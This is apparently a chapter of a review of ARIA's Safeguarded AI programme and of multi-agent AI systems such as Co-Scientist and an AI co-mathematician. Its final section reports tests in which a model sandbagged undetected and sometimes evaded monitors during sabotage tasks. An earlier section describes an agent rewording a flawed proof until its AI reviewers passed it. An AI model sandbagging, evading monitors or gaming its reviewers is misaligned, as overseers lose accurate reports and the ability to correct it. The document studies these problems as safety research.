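The check can also continue after deployment. Dalrymple lists several ways to train a controller that can pass, one of which adds a fast verifier and a simple backup controller. If the AI is about to empty a large battery while prices are high, the verifier must first show that the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the wind might drop and leave the backup short of power, the verifier blocks the action and the backup takes over. The same happens if the verifier runs out of time. The backup can still recover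 because the verifier established this before allowing the previous action. If the grid starts in a recoverable state, it therefore stays recoverable for as long as the model is accurate.

### Three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute a claim that sceptics might make.

| Area | Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
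| 1. Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | Experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications with a new tool | Open source |
| 2. Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete | In simulation, a controller with proven limits beats uncertified ones | Secret by default |
| 3. Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation runs such a system in practice | Owned by the teams |

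Area 1 covered theory, the software built on it, and interfaces for that software's users. Its central task was to develop the common modelling language proposed in the 2023 roadmap. This language was meant to connect models, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model, for instance, would change demand in a power grid model. The initial list of modelling languages to unify ranged from differential equations to the probabilistic models behind chatbots.

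He knew that AI researchers had tried for decades to write down human knowledge by hand, with disappointing results. The theorists would therefore design only the general form in which people and AI systems could describe things in the world, without deciding which things exist. Similarly, the rules for writing differential equations don't determine what the equations are about.

Area 2 had to produce the AI systems for modelling, proof search and training. Dalrymple wanted one organisation, ideally in the UK, to do this work under tight security. A method that makes AI provably follow any specification would also make it follow a criminal's, so he wanted a diverse board to decide what the organisation could publish. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant outside researchers couldn't freely test the part of the programme the gatekeeper most depended on.

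Area 3 would look for tasks where current methods work but struggle with larger cases. One candidate was balancing Britain's power grid, which ARIA said cost £7bn in 2022/3. Others included clinical trials, supply chains and mobile phone networks. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a demonstration, in at least one such field, of a system that performed better and was more robust than existing operations. Full use of the system in that field had to be worth billions of pounds.

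### From a power grid to a global agreement

A better power grid would be useful in itself, but Dalrymple hoped for much more. In what he called his most aspirational theory of change, the demonstrations would help persuade scientists worldwide of four things:

- People can use frontier AI only inside systems that provide quantitative safety guarantees.
- Such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI.
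- They could do so in less than 15 years.
- Meanwhile, they could provide more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI.

Companies and governments might then agree to take this route together. Dalrymple supported the argument with a simple game in which each of two sides chooses either safe AI or mainstream AI. A catastrophic accident scores 0, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned scores 1. He assumed a 50 per cent chance of an accident with mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent with safe AI. He also assumed that if only one side chose safe AI, it would have a 5 per cent chance of winning the race, and that losing to aligned mainstream AI would score 0.1.

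| Own choice | Other side chooses safe | Other side chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Neither side gains by switching alone if both choose safety (0.66 against 0.51) or if both choose mainstream AI (0.28 against 0.08). Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Each side would cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same, and with these numbers it would need to think the other at least 57 per cent likely to choose safety.

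This helps explain why Dalrymple wanted area 1 to be open source. If rivals can check the proof certificates for each other's AI systems, they have some reason to trust each other. In a footnote, he suggests that cryptography could even let them verify a proof without seeing the system's secrets, though this would take a lot of computation.

The weakest step in the argument is from the demonstration to the consensus. Dalrymple's criteria for area 3 exclude problems that scientists don't yet understand or can't measure in enough detail. He preferred cases where the only difficulty was "a lot of moving parts". Such problems are right for a first attempt, but defending humanity against a hostile AI would require a model of what people and the AI might do. Success with a power grid would be little evidence that anyone could build such a model.

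Dalrymple had a precedent for the narrower ambition in DARPA's HACMS project, which had used formal verification to protect a small drone from hackers. He told TNW that the programme resembled HACMS, and that proofs can rule out vulnerabilities only under assumptions about how far and how fast an attacker can interfere with the physical machine.

### Is 5 per cent enough?

One early reader of the thesis liked the idea but doubted that anyone would adopt it. The reader argued that if a safe system provides only 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI, users in effect face a safety tax of 95 per cent, and that the plan would probably need worldwide enforcement to stop bad actors from relaxing the constraints. Another reader replied that, as they understood it, the 5 per cent applied only until the acute risk period ended, and that Dalrymple had a governance plan as well as a technical one.

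The reply is correct about the thesis, and the delay matters a great deal in Dalrymple's game. He discounts future value at 5.33 per cent a year. At that rate, the first ten years account for about 40 per cent of all the value AI will ever produce, and the later years for about 60. If safe AI provides a fraction α₀ of the possible value for ten years and all of it afterwards, the total is:

α = 0.405α₀ + 0.595.

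Dalrymple assumed that α₀ would be 16.9 per cent for a successful programme, which makes α about 0.66. Even if α₀ were 5 per cent, α would be about 0.62. In his game, two sides that have both chosen safety would stick to it even if safe AI earned nothing for ten years.

But that result depends on the 50 per cent chance of an accident. Dalrymple chose this figure as the least confident estimate possible, not as a forecast. With his other numbers unchanged, the value that safe AI has to provide in those ten years rises steeply as the assumed danger falls:

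| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | Minimum share of AI's value from the safe route |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 10% | 78% |

A company that puts the chance at 10 per cent would therefore abandon the agreement unless safe AI were nearly as profitable as the alternative. The first reader's objection applies most strongly to the companies Dalrymple most needed to persuade, those that don't think their AI is very dangerous.

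An ordinary customer, such as a grid operator, instead compares a new controller with the one it has, and may be unable to use unverified AI at all. Dalrymple chose such industries because unreliability already kept AI out of them. This answers the worry about users better than anything in the game does, but it works only where customers or regulators insist on a guarantee. Dalrymple excluded entertainment, media, advertising and sales from the fields where reliability was key.

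### Which components survived

In March 2024, when Dalrymple stopped using "OAA" as a proper noun, he still counted the ARIA programme as an open agency architecture. LessWrong's topic page on the OAA, last edited that April, sent readers to the ARIA thesis for the most up-to-date explanation. Much of the earlier design was indeed there:

| OAA component | First ARIA thesis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
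| Single world-scale model | A common language, with a separate model for each application | Narrowed |
| Credal sets | Part of the planned language | Kept |
| AI modellers, human review and version control | Areas 1 and 2 | Kept |
| Help with writing specifications | Interfaces in area 1 | Kept |
| Boundaries as a general safety specification | A formula for harm, with the definition of "harmed" left open | Absent |
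| Training with a verified simulator | Training on failures that the verifier finds | Kept |
| Model checking and proof certificates | The gatekeeper's main check | Kept |
| Bargaining solver | Suggestions to help stakeholders agree | Narrowed |
| Human choice among plans | Choice of specification, then a decision whether to deploy | Narrowed |
| Top-level policy that directs narrower ones | Separate controllers for separate tasks | Absent |
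| Deadlines for policies | No general rule | Absent |
| Ending the acute risk period | A possible use after the programme | Postponed |

The *world-scale model* remained a long-term hope. Compatible models of grids, epidemics and supply chains might one day be combined into something like it, but nobody had to build it within four years. This removed the largest practical obstacle to the OAA, but it also meant the programme could succeed completely without testing whether people can model the whole world well enough to protect it.

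The 2022 design was meant to end acute risk. That goal appears in the thesis's theory of change and in the assumptions behind the game, while the demonstrations concern ordinary industries. A public agency can judge within a few years whether a controller saves money on a power grid, but not whether a plan would protect humanity from rogue AI.

*Stakeholder bargaining* became part of what Dalrymple called a "sociotechnical gate" in area 2, where diverse groups would decide which risks were acceptable, consider compromises suggested by software, and approve or reject each deployment. ARIA later funded six teams to work on such questions under a new heading in area 1. One team, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, studies how to combine people's differing preferences about safety. Bargaining remained a research subject but was no longer a required step in every decision.

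From Drexler's point of view, *human choice among plans* changed most. Both his model and the OAA generate many candidate plans, but Dalrymple's new workflow needs only one controller that passes. People choose what the controller must achieve and whether to use it. A grid operator who wanted to compare three controllers would have to ask for three.

Dalrymple's description of the programme as an open agency architecture (OAA) is still fair, because separate AI systems propose models, train controllers and search for proofs, while people decide what to approve. But calling it the latest version of the whole OAA would be an overstatement.

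### Guaranteed safe AI and Yoshua Bengio

In May 2024, a month after the launch, Dalrymple and 16 co-authors published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The co-authors included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as specialists in formal verification such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. The paper used "guaranteed safe AI" for any approach that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and gave Dalrymple's thesis as one of seven central examples. This placed his architecture in a family of research programmes, some of them older than his.

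The definition covers more than the gatekeeper in Dalrymple's thesis. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer a formal proof, but when nobody can find one, they accept an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm, provided the estimate becomes reliable with more computation. The definition could include the work of researchers who shared the aim but doubted that proofs would be available. It also made the label less informative, because a reader has to check how strong each guarantee is.

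They argued partly from the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. The comparison is a good reason to want a theory, though it can't show that such a theory exists for AI.

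Bengio joined the programme as its scientific director on 7 August 2024, according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024). He had won the Turing Award for computing, and his own research on a "Cautious Scientist" AI had aims similar to the programme's. In 2023 he had complained that current methods of training frontier AI gave no quantitative safety guarantees.

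ARIA had announced the £59m before the paper and the appointment, so neither can explain its original decision. Bengio's earlier support may have helped, since Dalrymple cited him in both the opportunity space and the thesis. The paper and the appointment probably did more to make the programme credible to the people it still had to recruit. In the thesis, Dalrymple had listed as an open question whether he could attract strong enough people in the UK for the machine-learning work. Bengio was to advise on the whole programme, concentrating on machine learning and applications. ARIA planned to give a single non-profit £18m for the machine-learning work, but later cancelled the award.

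## What the programme built and dropped, 2024–2026

The £18m that ARIA cancelled in late 2025 was the largest sum in any of the programme's original calls. By then, mathematicians and application teams had been working for about a year.

### Where the money went

ARIA (2024) began with £3.5m for mathematical theory. It then sought software developers to turn the theory into a platform and design its user interfaces. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of that call, *ARIA* (2025), gave a budget of £14.2m for an expected three to six teams. ARIA also offered £3.4m to researchers in economics, law, politics and the social sciences. For applications, ARIA (2024) planned £5.4m for ten teams and £8.4m for a second phase about a year later. The cybersecurity call came in May 2026, after the change of course.

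| Area | Sum on offer | Teams | Latest position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5m for the first year | 22 projects | 15 active, 7 closed |
| Platform and interfaces | £14.2m | 3 to 6 expected | Under development |
| Social and legal questions | £3.4m | 6 | Research |
| Machine learning | £18m | Up to 5 to write proposals | Cancelled |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4m | 9 | Allowed to finish |
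| Applications, second phase | £8.4m | None | Dropped |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | 3 to 6, and 1 to attack their work | No teams announced |

ARIA moved the £18m to tooling, which brings the tooling total to £39.1m. Adding £5.4m for the pilots and £20m for cybersecurity gives £64.5m, which is £5.5m more than the programme's £59m. ARIA either paid out less than some calls offered or found more money.

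### One language for many models

ARIA wants its theory teams to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. Many of the 22 projects are in category theory, probability or logic. Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory project is among the seven closed ones, though "closed" may only mean that the grant ended.

Nora Ammann, who wrote the programme's second thesis, compares the most ambitious version of this work to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind the database language SQL. Ammann wants the programme's language to cover systems that mix software with physical processes, chance with Knightian uncertainty, and ordinary components with neural networks.

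One difficulty is joining proofs about separate parts. Engineers often prove that a system settles down by finding a *Lyapunov function*, a score that is zero at the target state and falls at every step until the system gets there. Take two neighbouring regions of a power grid, and let x and y be how far each is from its target frequency. Alone, each region's controller removes a fifth of the error every second. Once a cable connects them, each region also picks up a tenth of its neighbour's error:

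x′ = 0.8x + 0.1y and y′ = 0.8y + 0.1x.

If both errors are at most L now, each is at most 0.8L + 0.1L = 0.9L a second later. The limit shrinks by a tenth every second, so both regions settle. Each region's engineers only had to assume a limit on the other region's error and guarantee the same limit on their own, without seeing the other's model. With a stronger cable that passes on three tenths of the error, the limit after a second becomes 1.1L and the proof fails. This is the correct result, because two equal errors would then grow by 10 per cent a second even though each controller works by itself.

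Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions in this way. Ammann cites it in the thesis, along with CatColab, an online environment from the Topos Institute where people build formal models together. CatColab is working software, but it covers only the model-writing part of a working prototype, so it belongs at level 2, component code, on the four-level scale.

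### What the pilots produced

ARIA wanted the first application teams to find out what customers needed, collect data and design tests for controllers. In a procurement notice, ARIA called the resulting specifications benchmarks for the entire research programme. They would have been at level 4 if rival controllers had competed on them. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were taking part by April 2025, and Oxford led two of the projects.

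ARIA gives the most detail about SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management). Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH lead the team, which studies how medicines get from factories to patients. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. The team is also working with industrial partners to build and test products.

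This is useful preparation, because guarantees based on a supply chain model are useless if the model leaves out what the chain's managers worry about. But ARIA mentions no specification, controller or proof from SAILS, and gives no figure for the size of the models. Judging by ARIA's account, the project is at level 2.

A small working prototype in the same field wouldn't need much more. Suppose a depot receives a drug once a month, and each delivery fails with a probability between 2 and 5 per cent, independently of the others. Each successful delivery restores the stock to two months' supply, so the depot runs out only if two deliveries in a row fail. The specification allows at most a 1 per cent chance of running out within 12 deliveries.

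| Stock after each delivery | Chance of running out, at 2% | Chance of running out, at 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.4% | 2.6% | Fails |
| Three months | Below 0.01% | 0.1% | Passes |

The parts still missing are a program that proposes stock levels and another that checks them against the whole range. The harder work would then be accounting for what this model leaves out, such as a drug that expires in ten weeks, or a fire at the only factory that makes it, which would stop every delivery at once.

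The Atari prototype that ARIA invited in January 2025 would have been another cheap way to combine the parts, but ARIA's list of funded projects shows no sign of one.

### Stopping the machine-learning award

ARIA (2025) split the machine-learning competition into two phases. In the first, up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, would spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. The winner would then receive the £18m.

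In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that shortly before applications for the second phase closed, he told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that they could. He and the chief executive quickly agreed to stop.

His reason was the speed of AI progress. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also exceeded expectations. He therefore thought that many of the capabilities the £18m was meant to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that the money would achieve more if spent on tools the new models could use.

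This is convincing for writing formal models and searching for proofs, and it fits Segerie's verdict on language models that write PRISM. A benchmark that ARIA cites in its 2026 cybersecurity call gives firmer evidence. Off-the-shelf language models had to write programs that provably met the benchmark's 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The specifications were already complete, so the benchmark doesn't test whether AI can help people write good ones.

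The argument is weaker for the controllers. In the first thesis, Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning organisation to show that a controller with proven limits could outperform uncertified ones. A language model that writes correct software won't necessarily be good at training a neural network to run a power grid within proven limits. Stopping the award left no dedicated team to compare the two kinds of controller, even though sceptics had doubted this part of the plan.

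ARIA gained some openness, because the tooling is open source, whereas Dalrymple had wanted the machine-learning work to be secret by default. He hoped AI companies would train their next models on tasks from the toolkit, such as verifying a firewall. Unless the specification is weak, cheating is harder on these tasks than on ordinary programming tasks, where a model can earn a reward for code that merely passes the tests. Here it earns a reward only if a proof checker confirms that the code meets the specification in every case.

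### From agreement to resilience

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second application phase. The existing pilots could continue to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

This time ARIA gave another reason besides faster AI. The applications were meant to show a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, and so help persuade companies and governments to restrict dangerous systems. But ARIA concluded that events had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann added in the second thesis that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

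Faster AI made the specialised machine-learning work seem unnecessary, and the wide release of powerful models undermined the political purpose of the demonstrations. A successful trial on a power grid would still have saved money, but ARIA no longer expected it to lead to a global agreement in time.

ARIA chose *resilience* instead, which means making software and infrastructure harder to damage whatever AI other people build. Dalrymple wanted to start with computing because he expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme had to make a difference sooner, and information technology gives much faster feedback. He also wanted a toolkit that would let people properly oversee AI systems that carry out long, complex research tasks by themselves. He had already suggested a formally verified firewall as the leading demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once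 used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, and a verified component at each end could protect them without a complete redesign.

Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser. Ammann, its technical specialist since before it began, succeeded him as director. ARIA said the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. By then Kathleen Fisher had become ARIA's chief executive. She had led HACMS, the verified software project that Dalrymple took as a precedent.

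### What Ammann's thesis keeps

Ammann published the second thesis in May 2026. Its main product is a toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write models, programs and proofs, while a small team of people directs and audits them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Unlike the version-control software that programmers use, the toolkit's planned database would check proofs whenever anybody saves or combines work. Suppose the factory's noise limit is 80 decibels and its current noise is 76. One agent speeds up a pump, which adds 3 decibels, and another specifies a thinner wall, which also adds 3. Each agent works on its own copy and can prove that its change leaves the noise at 79. Ordinary version control would combine the changes without a warning, since they affect different lines of text, and the noise would reach 82. Ammann's database would report that the combined version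 breaks the noise limit. It would recheck only what the changes affected, because checking everything would be too slow for thousands of agents.

For systems with neural controllers, Ammann wants AI to search for certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which are hard to find but much easier to check. The database would store each certificate with the model it applies to. If a certificate failed, the database would also store the counterexample for use in later searches. These were still aims in May 2026, although ARIA said it was already building and testing the wider toolkit.

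Much of the open agency survives in this plan, but the parts concerned with deciding what AI may do have become research topics or disappeared:

| Feature | Second thesis |
|---|---|
| Separate AI systems that propose models and proofs | Kept, with many more agents |
| Common modelling language with Knightian uncertainty | Kept |
| Small trusted proof checker | Kept |
| Help for people in stating what they want | Kept |
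| Auditing of specifications and assumptions | Kept, with more emphasis |
| Bargaining over acceptable risks | Research topic |
| Human choice among finished plans | No required step |
| Gatekeeper as a general condition for using powerful AI | No longer the goal |
| Worldwide agreement on safe AI | No longer the goal |

*Elicitation*, the work of helping people express their goals and requirements, now includes knowledge that is spread across several people or hard to put into words. Ammann also wants tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases where a specification gives a bad result. She emphasises auditing because, if AI makes proofs easy to produce and a small program checks them, most of the remaining mistakes will be in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to judge.

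Work on bargaining has moved further from deployment. Ammann asks how groups can combine their preferences about risk when those preferences are only partly known, which is more realistic than the exact scores in the 2023 bargaining examples. ARIA funds Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation to study specifications that people write through public deliberation. Another of its six sociotechnical teams works on verifying AI safety without exposing private information, an idea Dalrymple mentioned only in a footnote in 2024. But no project has to put its plan to a vote of the people it affects, which the OAA would have required.

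A version of the gatekeeper remains possible for individual systems. Ammann describes a controller with a monitor and a certified backup as something to attempt once the tools are mature. This design is much like the grid controller in the first thesis. She was considering another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

Ammann also asks whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, an assumption the OAA had tried to avoid. Proof checking lets people use an AI agent's proof without trusting the agent, but she admits that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. An untrustworthy agent that helped draft a specification could leave a gap in it that a correct proof wouldn't reveal.

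### The cybersecurity call

ARIA opened the £20m call on 20 May 2026. By then, AI was finding serious flaws in widely used software. ARIA noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

ARIA argued that defenders could gain a lasting advantage by proving that important software always behaves as specified. This argument does not cover attacks through social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA estimated that attacks without phishing, social engineering or a compromised supplier cause 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks.

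Three to six *blue teams* would each receive about £2.5m to £3.5m to build and verify software. A single *red team* would try to break all of it. Work would proceed in eight-week sprints:

1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification. The red team can watch.
2. For one week, the red team attacks the component and reports what it tried.
3. For one week, the blue team studies the report and agrees the next target with ARIA.

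Six weeks is very short by past standards. The seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA. At that rate, four people would verify about 160 lines in a six-week sprint. ARIA therefore made AI central to the call and expected teams to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. At that limit, computing would cost £1.4m over seven sprints, around half of a typical award.

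One suggested target shows what a team would have to specify. WireGuard is software for encrypted connections between devices, and a company that uses it needs a *control plane*, a system that decides which devices may connect and gives them the necessary keys. In simplified form, the requirement is:

device d can reach device e at time t ⇒ the policy allows d to reach e at time t.

Suppose a thief takes a laptop and the company revokes its access. A server may not receive the update until two seconds later, so the requirement would be false for those two seconds. If the thief blocks the message, the requirement could be false for much longer. The engineers could make every permission expire after 60 seconds unless the control plane renews it, then prove that a revoked device loses access within that time. The company would have to judge whether 60 seconds is short enough. The proof would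 also depend on WireGuard's encryption working and on the company having identified its devices correctly.

The sprints are the part of the programme that most resembles Drexler's model. Blue teams propose systems, independent critics attack them, and people choose what to do next. ARIA won't appoint the same organisation to both sides, but both sides could use the same AI models and so might share blind spots.

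A finished component could reach level 3 within the narrow domain of software. Its world model would describe the program and what an attacker can do, AI systems would generate the code and the proof, and a small program would check the result. It is less certain that outsiders could test it. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, but the teams own the software. If they haven't moved towards deploying it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may require them to release it.

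Applications closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA planned to notify applicants by 31 July and start the projects on 1 September, early enough for a team to finish one sprint by early December. By then, ARIA still said on its funding page that it would announce the successful teams "in the coming months". It was also accepting further blue-team applications, but in quarterly batches instead of the roughly monthly reviews it had planned, and it hadn't set the next date. A team that joined in March 2027 would have time for about four sprints before the projects end in November.

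## Language-model systems with divided roles, 2023–2026

Drexler's version of the open agency did not require proofs, so anyone with access to a good language model could try to fill its roles. By 2026 Google had built two systems fairly close to his design, although their designers drew on how scientists and mathematicians work.

### AutoGPT and the safety-first argument

The first popular agent programs did not divide planning and criticism between separate systems. AutoGPT appeared at the end of March 2023, within days of Drexler's essay on role architectures. The user typed in a goal, a language model broke it into tasks, and the program fed each result back to the model to choose the next task. One instance of the model wrote the plan, and no other system criticised it. Users could choose to approve every action, but approving a web search is of little use if they can't see what actions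 it will lead to.

Still, AutoGPT kept its plans and notes as text that people could read and edit. That spring, *Language models are a potentially safe path to human level* argued that AI built on language models would be more transparent than AI trained by open-ended trial and error, and less prone to become an agent. A later reviewer thought the claim about agency was partly wrong, because people had deliberately built structures around language models to make them agents.

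Brendon Wong, who had been developing a knowledge-management system, argued in *Notes on the importance and implementation of safety first* that people could build such structures for safety as well as to make agents. A *cognitive architecture* is a set of linked parts that together behave intelligently, and Wong wanted designers to separate its planning, execution and long-term memory, and to make the parts communicate in readable language at a limited rate. A person, an ordinary program, or a model with little memory and few permitted actions could run each part. In the factory example, the system that draws the layout would have no way to order the machines.

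Wong said he was building an open agency from existing technology, with a simpler world model than Dalrymple's. He described such architectures as essentially fully interpretable and correctable by design. That claim is too strong, because people can read a message from one model to another without learning why the first model wrote it. A story on Wong's reading list shows another weakness. In the story, a language model with no goals of its own recommends code that calls the model repeatedly. When the user runs the code, the harmless model becomes part of a dangerous agent.

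### Hypotheses for the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of AI agents with different jobs:

1. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
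3. A reflection agent reviews them, much as a referee does for a journal.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, often by simulating a debate, and gives each an Elo rating like a chess player's.
5. An evolution agent improves the leading hypotheses, which then return to the tournament.
6. The scientist reads the results, adds ideas or changes the goal, and decides what to test.

Under the usual Elo formula, a hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about 76 per cent of its matches. But all the agents in the study, including the judge, ran on Gemini 2.0, so a rising rating could mean that the hypotheses were improving or that they were becoming more like those Gemini tends to rate highly. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't based on an independent ground truth.

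Laboratory tests are better evidence. Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists read its 30 best suggestions and chose five for testing, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Measuring how much the oncologists' choice added would require testing the other 25 as well.

The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had yet tried against this disease. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. In one line of leukaemia cells it reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 in a non-cancerous control. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750, so they were less sensitive to the drug than the control was. KIRA6 is a promising lead for one type of the disease, but laboratory tests were needed to show how narrow that lead was.

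It is harder to tell whether dividing the roles helped. Experts ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 research questions from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given every system an average of 2.5. Newer single models such as DeepSeek R1 were competitive on Co-Scientist's own Elo scale while using much less computing.

Co-Scientist's hypotheses have no effect until a person decides to run an experiment, which is one safeguard Drexler would recognise. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a system that borrows Co-Scientist's arrangement of experts working with agents and applies it to a commercial search engine. In this system, the agents also write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. The experts can still intervene, but there is no longer any slow laboratory work to give them time to think.

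### Proofs that have to satisfy reviewers

The AI co-mathematician comes closer to a whole agency. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that first discusses a problem with a mathematician. Work starts once the mathematician formally approves a research question and a list of goals. The coordinator then sets up parallel workstreams, each with its own agents and a report to write. Several AI reviewers must all approve a report before the system counts it as finished. If a workstream can't satisfy them, the mathematician sees a warning next to the unfinished report.

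The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open question about finite groups. It started one workstream to prove the answer was yes and another to prove it was no. An AI reviewer found a flaw in the first argument that came back. Lackenby read the argument, thought its strategy was very clever, and saw how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof.

This shows the value of criticism and human judgement, but the roles were less separate than they looked. The argument Lackenby read began in a workstream that was looking for counterexamples. A reviewer of that work noticed a way to prove the opposite, and the workstream switched to the reviewer's idea. Reviewers stay on from one round to the next, so the one that suggested the method may also have helped to judge it. Good colleagues also do both, which benefits mathematics, but an open agency relies on critics that have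 no stake in the plan.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the co-mathematician without human help on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself so that the developers couldn't see them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent), the highest score of any system at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, had scored 19 per cent.

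Drexler's proposal had lacked comparisons like this since 2023, though this one is not quite fair. The co-mathematician had its own tools and no limit on the number of model calls, whereas Epoch AI's standard test limits how much text a model can process. A single agent with the same tools and as much computing might have done as well. The co-mathematician also worked without a person in this test, so the result can't show what human choice adds.

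Using reviewers also created a problem, because an agent that couldn't repair a flawed argument sometimes kept revising it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw. Zheng and colleagues call this false consensus and say it is relatively rare.

Some invented numbers show how it can happen. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain flaw 10 per cent of the time, and the agent resubmits the argument ten times in new words without fixing it. The chance that it passes at least once is:

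1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If three reviewers must all approve in the same round and their mistakes are independent, the flaw gets through each round with probability 0.1³, and the chance over ten rounds is about 1 per cent. If the three always make the same mistakes, they are no better than one reviewer, and the chance over ten rounds is 65 per cent. Independence therefore matters more when review is repeated, because the agent gets many chances to find any blind spot its reviewers share.

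### Coding agents, and a comparison

Programmers use a looser division of roles. Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the success of tools such as Google Antigravity, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex to practices that software engineers already used. A design document can keep an agent on task for a long time, automatic tests check its work, and version control records every change. With plan approval, an agent usually writes a plan, the programmer accepts or edits it, and the same agent carries it out.

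The last step differs from Drexler's model, in which other systems carry out the approved text. The programmer also normally sees one plan, and accepting or rejecting it gives much less control than choosing among several.

The table scores these systems on five of Drexler's conditions.

| Condition | AutoGPT, 2023 | Co-Scientist | AI co-mathematician | Coding agent with plan approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
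| Diverse generators | No | Partly: many proposals, one model | Partly: parallel attempts, related models | No: usually one plan |
| Independent critics | No | Partly: separate role, same model | Partly: several reviewers, related models | Partly: tests, sometimes a second model |
| Human selection | Optional approval of actions | Yes | Partly: people approve goals and can steer | Partly: approval of one plan |
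| Bounded tasks | No | Yes: it only writes proposals | Partly: approved goals, but hours of unattended work | Mostly: one change to a program |
| Outside monitoring | No | Partly: scientists check results by experiment | Partly: users can inspect all the work | Depends on the company |

Systems that follow Drexler's pattern exist and are useful. Developers have been much better at separating roles than at filling them with systems that differ from one another, which would cost more.

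Outside monitoring is improving for some coding agents. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra that it monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, and that this takes significant computing power.

### What a readable plan reveals

Drexler expected people to be able to read an agency's plans because other systems would have to carry them out. Most of the recent evidence concerns a different kind of text, the *chain of thought*, which a model writes for itself while it works on a problem. AI companies use monitors, often other AI models, to search this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper in mid-2025 that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

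OpenAI's overview, published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. In adversarial tests, Astra went undetected while *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

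In most of these tests, OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, a model that reveals less of its reasoning there could get fewer flags without behaving better.

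How much this weakens Drexler's assumption depends on who carries out the plan. If the factory's written plan says to pour the foundations on Tuesday, the contractors will do so whatever the planner was thinking, and the board loses only a clue to why the planner preferred that site. A coding agent that executes its own plan could depart from it, and its chain of thought may be the only warning.

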